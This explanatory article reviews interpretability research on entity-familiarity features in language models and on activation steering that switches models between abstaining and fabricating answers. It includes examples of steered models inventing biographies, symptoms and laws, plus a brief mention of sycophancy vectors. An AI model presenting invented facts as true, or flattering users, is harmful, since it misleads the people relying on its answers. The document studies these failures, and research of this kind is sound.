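# Steering language models toward made-up factual answers: what the features do and what the models invent

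## What are a hallucinated answer, a feature and a steering direction?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sometimes it answers a factual question with a false or unsupported statement and presents it as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. If the model had no knowledge to draw on and made the answer up, the more specific term is fabrication, though some papers prefer confabulation. A model can also abstain, which means it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge.

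Researchers can shift a model between these behaviours by adding a chosen set of numbers to its internal state while it runs, which is called activation steering, or steering for short. Some versions make a model answer questions it would otherwise decline, and the answers contain invented facts. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so most experiments use open models with 1 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their results may not carry over to the largest systems of 2026.

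### One question, five outcomes

A user might ask a language model, "Where was the basketball player Wilson Brown born?" No such player exists. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the name as an example of an unknown entity, meaning a person, place or thing that the model can't recall any facts about. The model can respond in five ways.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
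| Correct answer | Impossible here, since there is no birthplace to name |
| Abstention | "I don't know of a player with that name." |
| Real but wrong value | "Wilson Brown was born in Chicago." |
| Invented value | "Wilson Brown was born in Castrell, Ohio." (there is no such town) |
| Broken text | "Brown born the born of of Wilson" |

Chicago and Castrell are both fabrications. Chicago is also a plausible filler, meaning a real thing of the right type for the question. With Castrell, the model made up the name as well as the fact.

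Some questions leave no room for an invented value. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. All three are real calendar dates, as almost any wrong answer would be. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, OpenAI's GPT-4o made one up, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". A study that asks only for dates will therefore find fillers and hardly any inventions, however prone the model is to inventing values.

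Abstention also differs from refusing a harmful request. A model may refuse to explain how to build a weapon even though it could. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by their reasons, with abstention depending on whether the model knows enough to answer.

### Why hallucination rates from different studies rarely match

A study that merges some of the five outcomes can make very different models look alike. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how much models know about a wide range of entities, the open models Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) and Gemma-2-9B (Google) each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.80% of the entities. But Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. By subtraction, Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%. A score that counted only correct answers would rate the two models equally. As Kalai and colleagues point out,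 it would also reward guessing over saying "I don't know", because a guess is sometimes correct.

Even papers that count abstentions divide by different totals. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30.

- *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers over all questions, which gives 30%. It reports wrong answers over answered questions as a separate error rate, which gives 43%.
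- Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide wrong answers by every question that the model failed to get fully right. That gives 50%.
- *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts answers to questions on which the model should have abstained, a number that these totals do not determine.

The mismatch is different for questions about made-up people. These questions have no correct answer, so 100% of a model's answers are wrong, even if it answers only once in a thousand tries.

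Definitions of hallucination also vary. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. It uses "confabulation" only for confident errors that persist however the question is rephrased, and "semantic illusion" for errors that some rephrasing corrects. No rephrasing can correct an answer about Wilson Brown, so under these definitions it is a confabulation unless some version of the question leads the model to admit doubt. For questions about real people, exact-match grading can also mark a valid answer wrong because the reference list lacks that spelling or alias (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026).

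Steering studies also merge different outcomes. Ferrando and colleagues search each response for stock phrases used to decline a question. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, ask a second language model whether the response contains invented information or admits ignorance, and they test separately for incoherent text. Neither method distinguishes an answer that names a real place, such as Chicago, from one that names an invented place, such as Castrell.

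### The residual stream, directions and probes

For each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B. The model's layers run in order, and each one reads the list and adds to its values. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single token. The final list is the sum of the starting values and everything these components added. The model uses it to compute a probability for every possible next token.

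A list of numbers is also a vector, a point or arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property, such as "this statement is true", and a direction is a fixed vector in that space that researchers take to represent the property. Treating features as directions is a working assumption that often holds well enough to be useful.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran models on simple true and false statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and recorded the activations, meaning the values in the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. They then subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones:

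d = μ(true) − μ(false)

What the two groups share cancels out, leaving a direction that points from false toward true. The same method works for known and unknown entities. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise.

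A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and the weights form a direction. Researchers often report how well such a score separates two groups as the AUROC, which is the chance that the score correctly ranks two cases picked at random, one from each group. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Ferrando and colleagues found one internal score in Gemma 2B that separated correct from mistaken answers with an AUROC of 0.732.

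A model can fail to act on information that yields a high AUROC. Nguyen and colleagues measured how strongly ten models leaned toward answering over abstaining, just before the first token of the response. This lean separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but the models still leaned toward answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The lean ranked the questions well, but the threshold for abstaining was too high.

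### Sparse autoencoders

Difference of means needs a property that the researcher has picked in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands, plus a fixed vector b, the bias:

x ≈ a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + aₙ(x)dₙ + b

Each unit of the SAE is called a latent. Latent number j has a fixed direction dⱼ and an activation value aⱼ(x) that depends on the input. Training penalises both the gap between x and its reconstruction and the number of latents with a value above zero. The second penalty keeps almost all latents at zero for any one token. Researchers try to work out what a latent represents by looking at the text on which it is active. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent that responds to unknown entities and is active on only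 about 0.5% of tokens in ordinary web text.

### Steering and ablation

To steer, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream as the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

The multiple α is the steering coefficient. If d comes from an SAE, steering amounts to raising one latent's activation by α and leaving the others unchanged.

For example, in two dimensions, let x = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. The amount of d in x is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 5 gives (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5), and the amount of d in the new vector is 7, an increase of α.

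Ablation removes the direction by subtracting however much of d the vector contains. The vector (2, 1) contains 2 units of d, so ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which contains none. Steering with α = −2 would have the same effect on this vector but would leave 1 of the 3 units of d in (1, 3), because steering adds the same multiple of d to every vector. Researchers can also ablate a direction permanently by editing the model's weights so that no component can add anything along it.

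A steering experiment also requires choosing which layer and tokens to change, among other things. The size of α is hard to compare across experiments, because models differ in the scale of their activations and papers differ in the length of d. For example, Ferrando and colleagues used coefficients of 400 to 550 on Gemma 2, about twice the length of the residual stream vector at the layers they steered, while Ardoin and colleagues mostly used coefficients between −8 and 8 on Llama 3 8B.

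The response to a single question can change quickly as α rises. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, a name unknown to the model. Without steering, it answered Berlin. At α = 200 it replied that it had no access to such personal details, and at 400 that it could find no information about him. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his surname to Barnhart. At 1,200 the response began with the fragment "criminator:" and continued with an ordinary abstention. A search for stock phrases would count that last response as an abstention, although the text was already breaking down.

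### Three meanings of confidence

Papers on hallucination use "confidence" for at least three things:

- **Assertive wording** is a property of the text. Kim and colleagues call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They do not use fluency as the test, because nearly everything that current models write is fluent.
- **Token probability** is the share of probability that the model gives to a token when it produces it.
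- **The internal estimate of knowledge** is a feature in the residual stream that tracks whether the model can recall an answer.

A model can state an answer confidently without giving it a high probability. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, each without a hedge, and the variation suggests that it gave none of them a probability near one. A model can also give a high probability to a false statement. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B, given "The city of Paris is not in", rates "France" as the most likely country to follow.

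Ferrando and colleagues tested whether their latents for known and unknown entities merely tracked how predictable each token was. Across three models, the correlations ranged from roughly zero to 0.067, though tokens that activated the unknown-entity latent tended to have somewhat lower probability.

### Why steer toward a fault?

Researchers steer models toward fabrication to learn whether a feature causes it or only accompanies it. A probe cannot show which, because it could separate unknown from known entities by spelling alone, using the unusual letter sequences that made-up names often contain. Adding a direction that represents only spelling should not make a model invent birthplaces.

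Marks and Tegmark showed that a direction's accuracy at detecting truth can be a poor guide to its effect on the model. They trained probes by several methods, and the probes were about equally accurate at telling true statements from false ones about the meanings of Spanish words. They then added each probe's direction while LLaMA-2-13B judged false statements, and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements true as firmly as it does real truths). A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, scored 0.13, while the difference of means from the same training statements scored 0.77. A direction from text with no factual content detected truth poorly but still scored 0.70, perhaps because truth and probability were strongly correlated in the test statements.

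A fall in fabrication is ambiguous evidence, since steering that garbles the text can also lower the count. Ardoin and colleagues saw fabrication rise with α and then decline at the highest values, possibly for this reason. Damage alone is less likely to make a model that had been abstaining invent a fluent answer, though it might do so by disrupting whatever normally triggers abstention.

Good experiments therefore include pushes of the same size in directions that should not matter. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their steering with ten random latents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds a stricter control by randomly flipping the label of each training example before taking the difference of means. The resulting vector comes from the same data and acts at the same layer, but it no longer encodes the property. In tests of sycophancy, the habit of flattering or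 agreeing with the user, random and shuffled-label vectors lowered the measured trait in 8 of 10 cases, while the real vector raised it to as much as 42.5 points. Because random pushes can also change behaviour, comparing the steered model only with the unsteered one is not enough.

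## Which internal features track whether a model knows an answer?

Some features in a language model respond to whether the model recognises the name in a question, and changing them can switch the model between answering and abstaining. Ferrando and colleagues found such features in the open model Gemma 2 2B, and Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Recognising a name is different from knowing the fact the question asks for. Some fabrications start when a model recognises a researcher's name, for example, but can't recall any of the researcher's papers.

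### Sorting names into known and unknown

Ferrando and colleagues began with 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each one, they collected attributes such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. They gave unfinished sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" to the base version of Gemma 2, which has only learned to continue text and lacks a chat model's further training to answer users. They then compared its continuations with the database.

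An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers dropped the rest. The entities come from a database of real things, so "unknown" describes the model's memory. Some labels are wrong, as the paper acknowledges, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or know things about an entity that the test didn't cover.

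### Finding latents that separate the two groups

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, where the model has the whole name available for the first time. They passed these recordings through Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2, and counted how often each latent was active. A latent's separation score for unknown entities is a simple difference:

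s(unknown) = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

If a latent is active on 8 of 10 unknown players and 1 of 10 known players, its score for unknown entities is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Its score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed, −0.7. A latent active on every name scores 0 on both.

A latent could score well on players by responding to something peculiar to players. The researchers therefore ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types of entity. With made-up numbers for two latents:

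| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers chose latent B over latent A, even though A has the higher average, because B works on everything. They also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off, so the model distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names about a third of the way through. The best latent for known entities is in layer 13 and the best for unknown ones is in layer 15, both in the range where scores had levelled off.

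The known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Odd spelling could explain the response to "Joordan", but not the response to the altered film and song titles, which consist of ordinary English words.

Both latents distinguish known from unknown entities, but imperfectly. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested them on 800 entities that were not used to select the latents. The known-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.745.

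Ferrando and colleagues also ran a test with 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. They repeated the search for latents in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, and counted how often each model's best latents were active on the titles of these songs.

| Share of new songs that activate the latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
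| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The pattern is in the expected direction in all three models. But in both Gemma models, the unknown-entity latent did not activate on almost half of the songs, perhaps because some titles also occur in older text. So the model may not know an entity even when this latent is inactive.

### Steering Gemma 2 between answering and abstaining

The SAEs were trained on the base model, which has no particular tendency to abstain. For the steering experiments, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a latent's direction, at their usual coefficients of 400 to 550, to the last token of the name and to the tokens that end the user's message. In a separate test, they edited the weights to remove the unknown-entity direction permanently.

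| Change to Gemma 2 2B | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|
| Add the unknown-entity direction | Rises to almost 100% for all four types |
| Add the known-entity direction | Falls slightly |
| Remove the unknown-entity direction from the weights | Falls a lot |

The ten random latents that served as controls acted at the same layer and strength.

In one example, Gemma correctly answered without steering that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio. With the unknown-entity direction added, it replied that it couldn't provide personal details such as birthplaces. In another, the unsteered model was asked when the player Wilson Brown was born and said it had no access to that kind of information. With the known-entity direction added, it called him a professional baseball player and gave his date of birth as 1 August 1994. The question hadn't mentioned baseball, so the steered model invented a career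 as well as a date.

Wilson Brown is a vivid example of steering toward fabrication, but the known-entity latent had a small effect on average. The equivalent latent in Llama 3.1 8B did not lower abstention, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the unknown-entity direction gives better evidence that one direction can suppress fabrication. A replication on the larger open model Qwen3.6-27B also found more hallucination after ablating several features together. The removal result is still incomplete evidence of fabrication, because a response without a stock abstention phrase may be evasive or garbled rather than contain an invented fact.

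Che and Li repeated the steering toward abstention on 400 questions and used a language model, GPT-5.6, to judge the responses. The judge counted any response that supplied an answer as an answer, however much it hedged. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%. The original method, a phrase search, gave 92% on the same steered responses, so it somewhat overstates the effect.

Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues argue that this later training made use of a recognition signal already present in the base model. The transfer from base to chat model suggests that abstention comes from this signal.

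### How the latents affect recall

The recognition latents also change how the model retrieves facts. When Gemma completes a sentence about an entity, attention heads in early layers gather the parts of the name into its last token. Heads in later layers then copy attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Each head scores every earlier token, and the score determines how much the head copies from that token.

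Ferrando and colleagues located these heads by activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with a known entity, saved part of its internal state, and inserted that part into a run with an unknown entity. If this made the model favour the first prompt's answer, such as "Lakers" over "Warriors", that part carried the relevant information.

Two of the most important heads were in layers 18 and 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promoted words such as "NBA", "Clippers" and "Raptors". For the song "Boombastic", they promoted "Jamaican" and "reggae". Some associations were looser. For the German town of Detmold, one head promoted "Westfalen" but also "Lancaster" and "Volkswagen".

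These heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to names, even known ones, and steering with the known-entity direction increased their attention to unknown names. The steering coefficient in Gemma was 100, at most a quarter of the strength used in the abstention experiments.

Ferrando and colleagues compared these shifts with the effects of ten random latents on 100 prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent raised average attention significantly more than the random latent in all ten comparisons, and the unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more in nine. In Llama 3.1 8B, the known-entity latent did so in seven comparisons and the unknown-entity latent in all ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-entity latent did so in all ten and the unknown-entity latent in only one, although that model's second-best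 unknown-entity latent did so in nine.

In these tests the model completed sentences, so the results explain a change in recall more directly than a change in abstention. Weak recall could prompt the chat model to abstain, but the unknown-entity direction might also affect abstention in another way. Extra attention to an unknown name cannot retrieve a birthplace the model never learned. It may only bring in loose associations like those Detmold produced.

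### Asking the model whether it knows

Abstention is an indirect sign of what a model registers about a name, so Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly: "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no." They measured the difference between the raw scores for "Yes" and "No" that the model converts into probabilities.

Adding the unknown-entity direction shifted Gemma toward "No" for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction shifted it slightly toward "Yes" for unknown ones. The latents therefore influence what Gemma reports about its own knowledge. Those reports were already unreliable without steering, because Gemma favoured "Yes" even for entities on which it had failed every factual question.

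The researchers then looked for features that predict a wrong answer when the model does answer. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, and an SAE for layer 13 of 18. They removed every abstention, and all questions about basketball players because the model abstained on nearly all of them. For the remaining questions about films, cities and songs, they compared the SAE's features just before the response began.

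One latent was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with the AUROC of 0.732 mentioned earlier. In ordinary web text, this latent is active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as that a fire's cause is still under investigation or that a game's platforms are "TBA".

Unlike the recognition latents, which are measured at the last token of a name such as LeBron James, before Gemma has read the question that follows, this uncertainty latent is measured at the end of the prompt. It could therefore in principle reflect that the player is familiar but the requested fact is missing. However, an AUROC of 0.732 leaves many mistakes undetected, and the comparison does not show that the latent causes errors or abstentions.

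### Do the latents matter at their normal strength?

Steering at twice the length of the residual stream vector can show what a direction is able to do. It says less about what the latent does in an ordinary conversation. Che and Li addressed this by measuring the unknown-entity latent on 400 unsteered questions about unknown entities. Its median value was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7. The published steering pushes it to about 118. (Adding 400 units along the direction raises the measured value by only about 113, because the SAE registers roughly 0.28 for each unit.)

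Che and Li then set the latent to chosen values at the last token of the name:

| Value of the latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (high, but within the normal range) | 38.5% |
| 117.8 (the value that steering reaches) | 49.0% |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be chance. The extreme value had a clear effect, but a much smaller one than the published steering, which also changes the tokens after the name.

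Another test copied latent values between matched questions. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on questions about unknown entities than on similar questions about known ones. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value from an unknown name to a known one reproduced only 12% of this gap, and copying the known-entity latent's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

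The known-entity latent also failed a test with alternative names. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the latent's value recovered none. The whole vector therefore carries useful information that this latent alone does not.

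A broader direction did better in the swap test. Che and Li computed it as the difference between the mean activations for known and unknown entities. Giving known names the values of unknown ones along this direction reproduced 27% of the abstention gap in Gemma and 89% in Llama 3.1 8B. The reverse swap removed 61% of the gap in Gemma but only 7% in Llama. Llama can apparently still abstain through other mechanisms when this direction is changed at a single token.

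These results weaken the claim that Gemma normally relies on the two published latents, but they do not contradict the effect of editing the weights. That edit removes a direction at every layer and token, while Che and Li's swaps changed one layer at one token. They also tested a separate direction for refusing instructions, and found that removing it everywhere lowered refusals by 45 points, compared with about 5 points when they removed it at a single place.

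### A stronger effect in a newer model

A difference-of-means direction for familiarity produced far more fabrication in Gemma-4-12B than the known-entity latent did in Gemma 2. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 who did not exist. The direction was the average activation for the well-known athletes minus the average for the other two groups.

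Adding the familiarity direction at layer 30 reduced abstention on the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero. Coherent answers about them rose from 27% to 100%, with the model inventing biographies. Steering the opposite way raised abstention on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Random directions of the same length never produced an abstention in Polish. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, the random directions made every response incoherent.

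The steering vector that eliminated abstention was about 13% as long as the activation vector, compared with roughly 200% in the Gemma 2 experiments. However, Brzezinka applied it at every token, including those the model generated in its answer, so the result does not show that the model's own familiarity signal normally determines whether it abstains. Brzezinka also built the direction from the same athletes used as test cases, so the effect on new names could be smaller.

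Models can have an internal signal of whether a name is familiar and still never abstain. Brzezinka trained probes on Gemma-4-12B, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B that separated real from invented names with AUROCs between 0.859 and 0.934. Letter patterns alone reached 0.786, so spelling may account for part of this. Yet Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never abstained in 1,600 answers each, while Gemma abstained on 52% to 64% of answers about real people and only 3% of those about cities. Later training seems to determine whether a model acts on familiarity, and for which topics. Che and Li also cite work which found that detecting an unknown name and controlling the response can involve different directions.

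### Abstention as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic studied the question through individual prompts instead of a large set of entities. It used a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues that replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, the transcoder represents its input with a small number of active features. An attribution graph then shows how those features influence one another and the next token of the response.

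The main example was a question about Michael Batkin, a name that the model does not recognise. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When the researchers put the question in chat format, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of him. They compared this response with the one about Michael Jordan, and the two graphs suggested the following mechanism:

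1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name activates features specific to that person. Those activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The "known" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

On this account, abstention is the default and recognition switches it off. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a test in which researchers changed the features during the Batkin question. When they activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The results were less clear in the reverse test, where suppressing the "known answer" features sometimes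 made the model answer the Michael Jordan question with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can fail without any steering. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined to answer.

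Several of the "known answer" features from the Michael Jordan prompt were also active on Karpathy's name, though more weakly than on Jordan's. None of the "known answer" features was active on Batson's. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features on the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually abstained. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batson question, the model made up an answer, and stronger activation had a stronger effect.

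Anthropic describes such misfires as cases in which the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy answer suggests a narrower failure, in which the model had enough information to choose a plausible deep-learning paper but failed to abstain when it lacked the specific fact.

The evidence for this mechanism comes from a few prompts, and some tests gave unexpected results. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the Michael Jordan question. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal values, which suggests that the graphs leave out part of the mechanism. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it reveals may come from the replacement components.

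### How well the two accounts agree

Both accounts say that features for known entities reduce abstention. They differ on which features have the most influence.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Boost "known" features | Slightly less abstention overall | Michael Batkin "plays chess" |
| Boost "unknown" features | Almost 100% abstention on unknown entities; also abstains on LeBron James | Not enough for abstention on Michael Jordan |
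| Suppress "unknown" features | Much less abstention | Michael Batkin "plays chess" |

Part of the difference may arise because Ferrando and colleagues changed one latent at a time, while Anthropic changed groups of related features. If recognition is spread over many features, a single latent captures only part of it. That would fit the known-entity latent's weak effect in Gemma and its failure in the swap test.

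The models may also have different defaults. Claude 3.5 Haiku may abstain unless it recognizes the entity, while Gemma 2 2B may answer unless an internal signal marks the name as unfamiliar. In Che and Li's samples, the unsteered Gemma abstained on only 33% to 37% of questions about unknown entities, so failing to recall an entity's attributes is usually not enough to make it abstain. No experiment has compared the two models directly, so this difference is a guess.

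The methods also cover different parts of the computation. Ferrando and colleagues found that recognition changes how much later heads attend to a name. Anthropic's attribution graphs do not explain why attention goes where it does, so they could miss the same effect in Claude. The experiments on Gemma did not test for a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default. Both mechanisms could exist in one model.

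### A small test in English and Arabic

A forum post describes an informal attempt to reproduce the Batkin result in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model assigned "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. When the prompt named Michael Batkin instead, the most likely next word was "golf" at 12.1%, with "basketball" at 3.4%. The post's author took 4,697 transcoder features that were active only on the Jordan prompt and added them to the Batkin prompt at several strengths.

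| Strength relative to the Jordan prompt | Probability of "basketball" for Batkin | Most likely next word |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.4% | golf |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5× | 1.6% | course |

The useful range was narrower in Arabic. The probability of the word for "ball" rose from 18.7% to 28.0% at normal strength but fell to 5.2% at double strength. At triple strength, the most likely next word was German. The Arabic prompt also changed the invented man's first name from Michael to Muhammad, so language was not the only difference.

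In another Arabic test, the model gave Dubai as the most likely location of the Eiffel Tower. Adding the Eiffel Tower features to a prompt about an invented tower transferred this error to that tower, raising the probability of Dubai from 2.8% to 7.5%.

Unlike the model in Anthropic's test, the base model here has no trained habit of abstaining, and it was already guessing a sport for Batkin. The added features probably included facts about Michael Jordan, such as his connection with basketball, so the test may have transferred a fact rather than activated a general switch for recognition. The author also looked for a shared switch and found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. Removing them lowered the correct prediction by only 1.8%, less than removing 535 random features did.

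## What happens to factual answers when a model is steered toward fabrication?

The 2023 paper on contrastive activation addition included a hallucination vector built from questions that forced the model to choose between two answers. Ardoin and colleagues object that most of those questions were synthetic and absurd, and that the paper did not report side effects on true answers. A forced choice also prevents the model from inventing its own answer.

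Ardoin and colleagues asked open questions instead, and looked for one direction that would raise or lower fabrication across many kinds of question. Earlier work had given single examples, in which boosting recognition features made Gemma 2 invent a career for Wilson Brown and made Claude 3.5 Haiku invent a sport for Michael Batkin.

### Questions about real and made-up things

The dataset has 1,510 questions in eight categories: English words, French words, proteins, celebrities, airports, medicine, law and culture. Each category has a balanced mix of real and made-up entities.

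| Category | Real | Made-up |
|---|---|---|
| English words | "law" | "brindish" |
| Proteins | Haemoglobin | Catalophorin |
| Airports | Dubai International | London Bao'an International |
| Medicine | Crohn's disease | Tachykinetic Tremor Syndrome |
| Culture | *The Birth of Venus* | *Echoes of a Silent Moon*, a film by "Lars Henrich" |

For words, proteins, celebrities and airports, only the name changes from prompt to prompt. The medical, legal and cultural questions vary in wording. The researchers came up with the entities with help from chatbots, then searched the web for the made-up names to check that no major results appeared.

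The model received no instruction to make things up and no prewritten start to its answer, so any fabrication in the unsteered responses was its usual behaviour.

### How they built the direction

The main experiments used the chat version of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The researchers built the direction in five steps:

1. **Choose a layer.** At each layer, they found the line that best separates questions about real entities from questions about made-up ones. They divided the gap between the two averages on this line by the spread within the groups. If the result is Δ, the layer's score is Δ / (1 + Δ), so a gap of three times the spread scores 0.75. The middle layers did best, and the researchers chose layer 14.
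2. **Record activations.** They saved the activation at the last token before the response begins.
3. **Compress them.** Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers used a sparse version, in which each direction involves only some of the 4,096 entries.
4. **Average.** They took the average of each group in the compressed space.
5. **Translate back and subtract.** They converted the two averages back into vectors of 4,096 numbers and subtracted one from the other.

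An ordinary difference of means skips the compression, so it keeps every difference between the groups, including accidental ones. In a made-up example with four entries, it might be (2.0, 0.1, −1.0, 0.2). If the sparse components involve only the first and third entries, the new vector is (2.0, 0, −1.0, 0). Ardoin and colleagues expected the new vector to disturb the model less.

They also tried the last token of the response and an average over the whole response. Both carried a strong signal, but the token before the response worked best. They take this as evidence that fabrication begins mainly as a reaction to the question, and that the rest of the answer follows from it.

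### Does the direction work on new kinds of question?

Ardoin and colleagues trained a classifier on the compressed activations from one category and applied it to the other seven. Training on celebrities gave 95.8% accuracy. Training on medical questions gave 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

The medical questions did contain the signal, since a classifier trained on all the other categories was 92.5% accurate on them. The compression step probably caused the failure. It ignores the labels and keeps whatever varies most, which may be the wording in a set of differently worded questions.

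The researchers also tested questions that mention an entity but require no knowledge of it. A classifier trained on requests for a celebrity's biography was 94.2% accurate on the other categories, while one trained on "What is the last letter of" the same names was 50.3% accurate. They conclude that the direction reflects the need to retrieve facts, not just whether a name is familiar. The compression might again partly explain the lower accuracy, because familiarity could still be present in the spelling questions without being what varies most.

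### Three answers about a disorder that does not exist

The researchers took one direction from the celebrity questions and used it to steer the model on all the other categories. A positive α steers the model toward fabrication and a negative α steers it away. Their main example is a question about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", a made-up condition.

| Steering | Llama's answer |
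|---|---|
| None | Headaches, migraines or facial pain, often with numbness or weakness in the limbs |
| Away from fabrication | There is no such disorder, and it seems to be fictional |
| Toward fabrication | Gradual loss of movement, sensation and mental ability, with changes in bone structure and body shape |

Llama invented symptoms even without steering, and steering it toward fabrication replaced them with other invented symptoms. The clearest change in this example is therefore the abstention.

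The same is true of most of the other published examples. Without steering, Llama described the made-up Provisional Equity Amendment Act of 1967 as addressing inequality in South Africa. At α = 8 it described a US law on property, and at α = −5 it answered that the act did not appear to be real. It also invented accounts of a protein and a celebrity both with and without positive steering.

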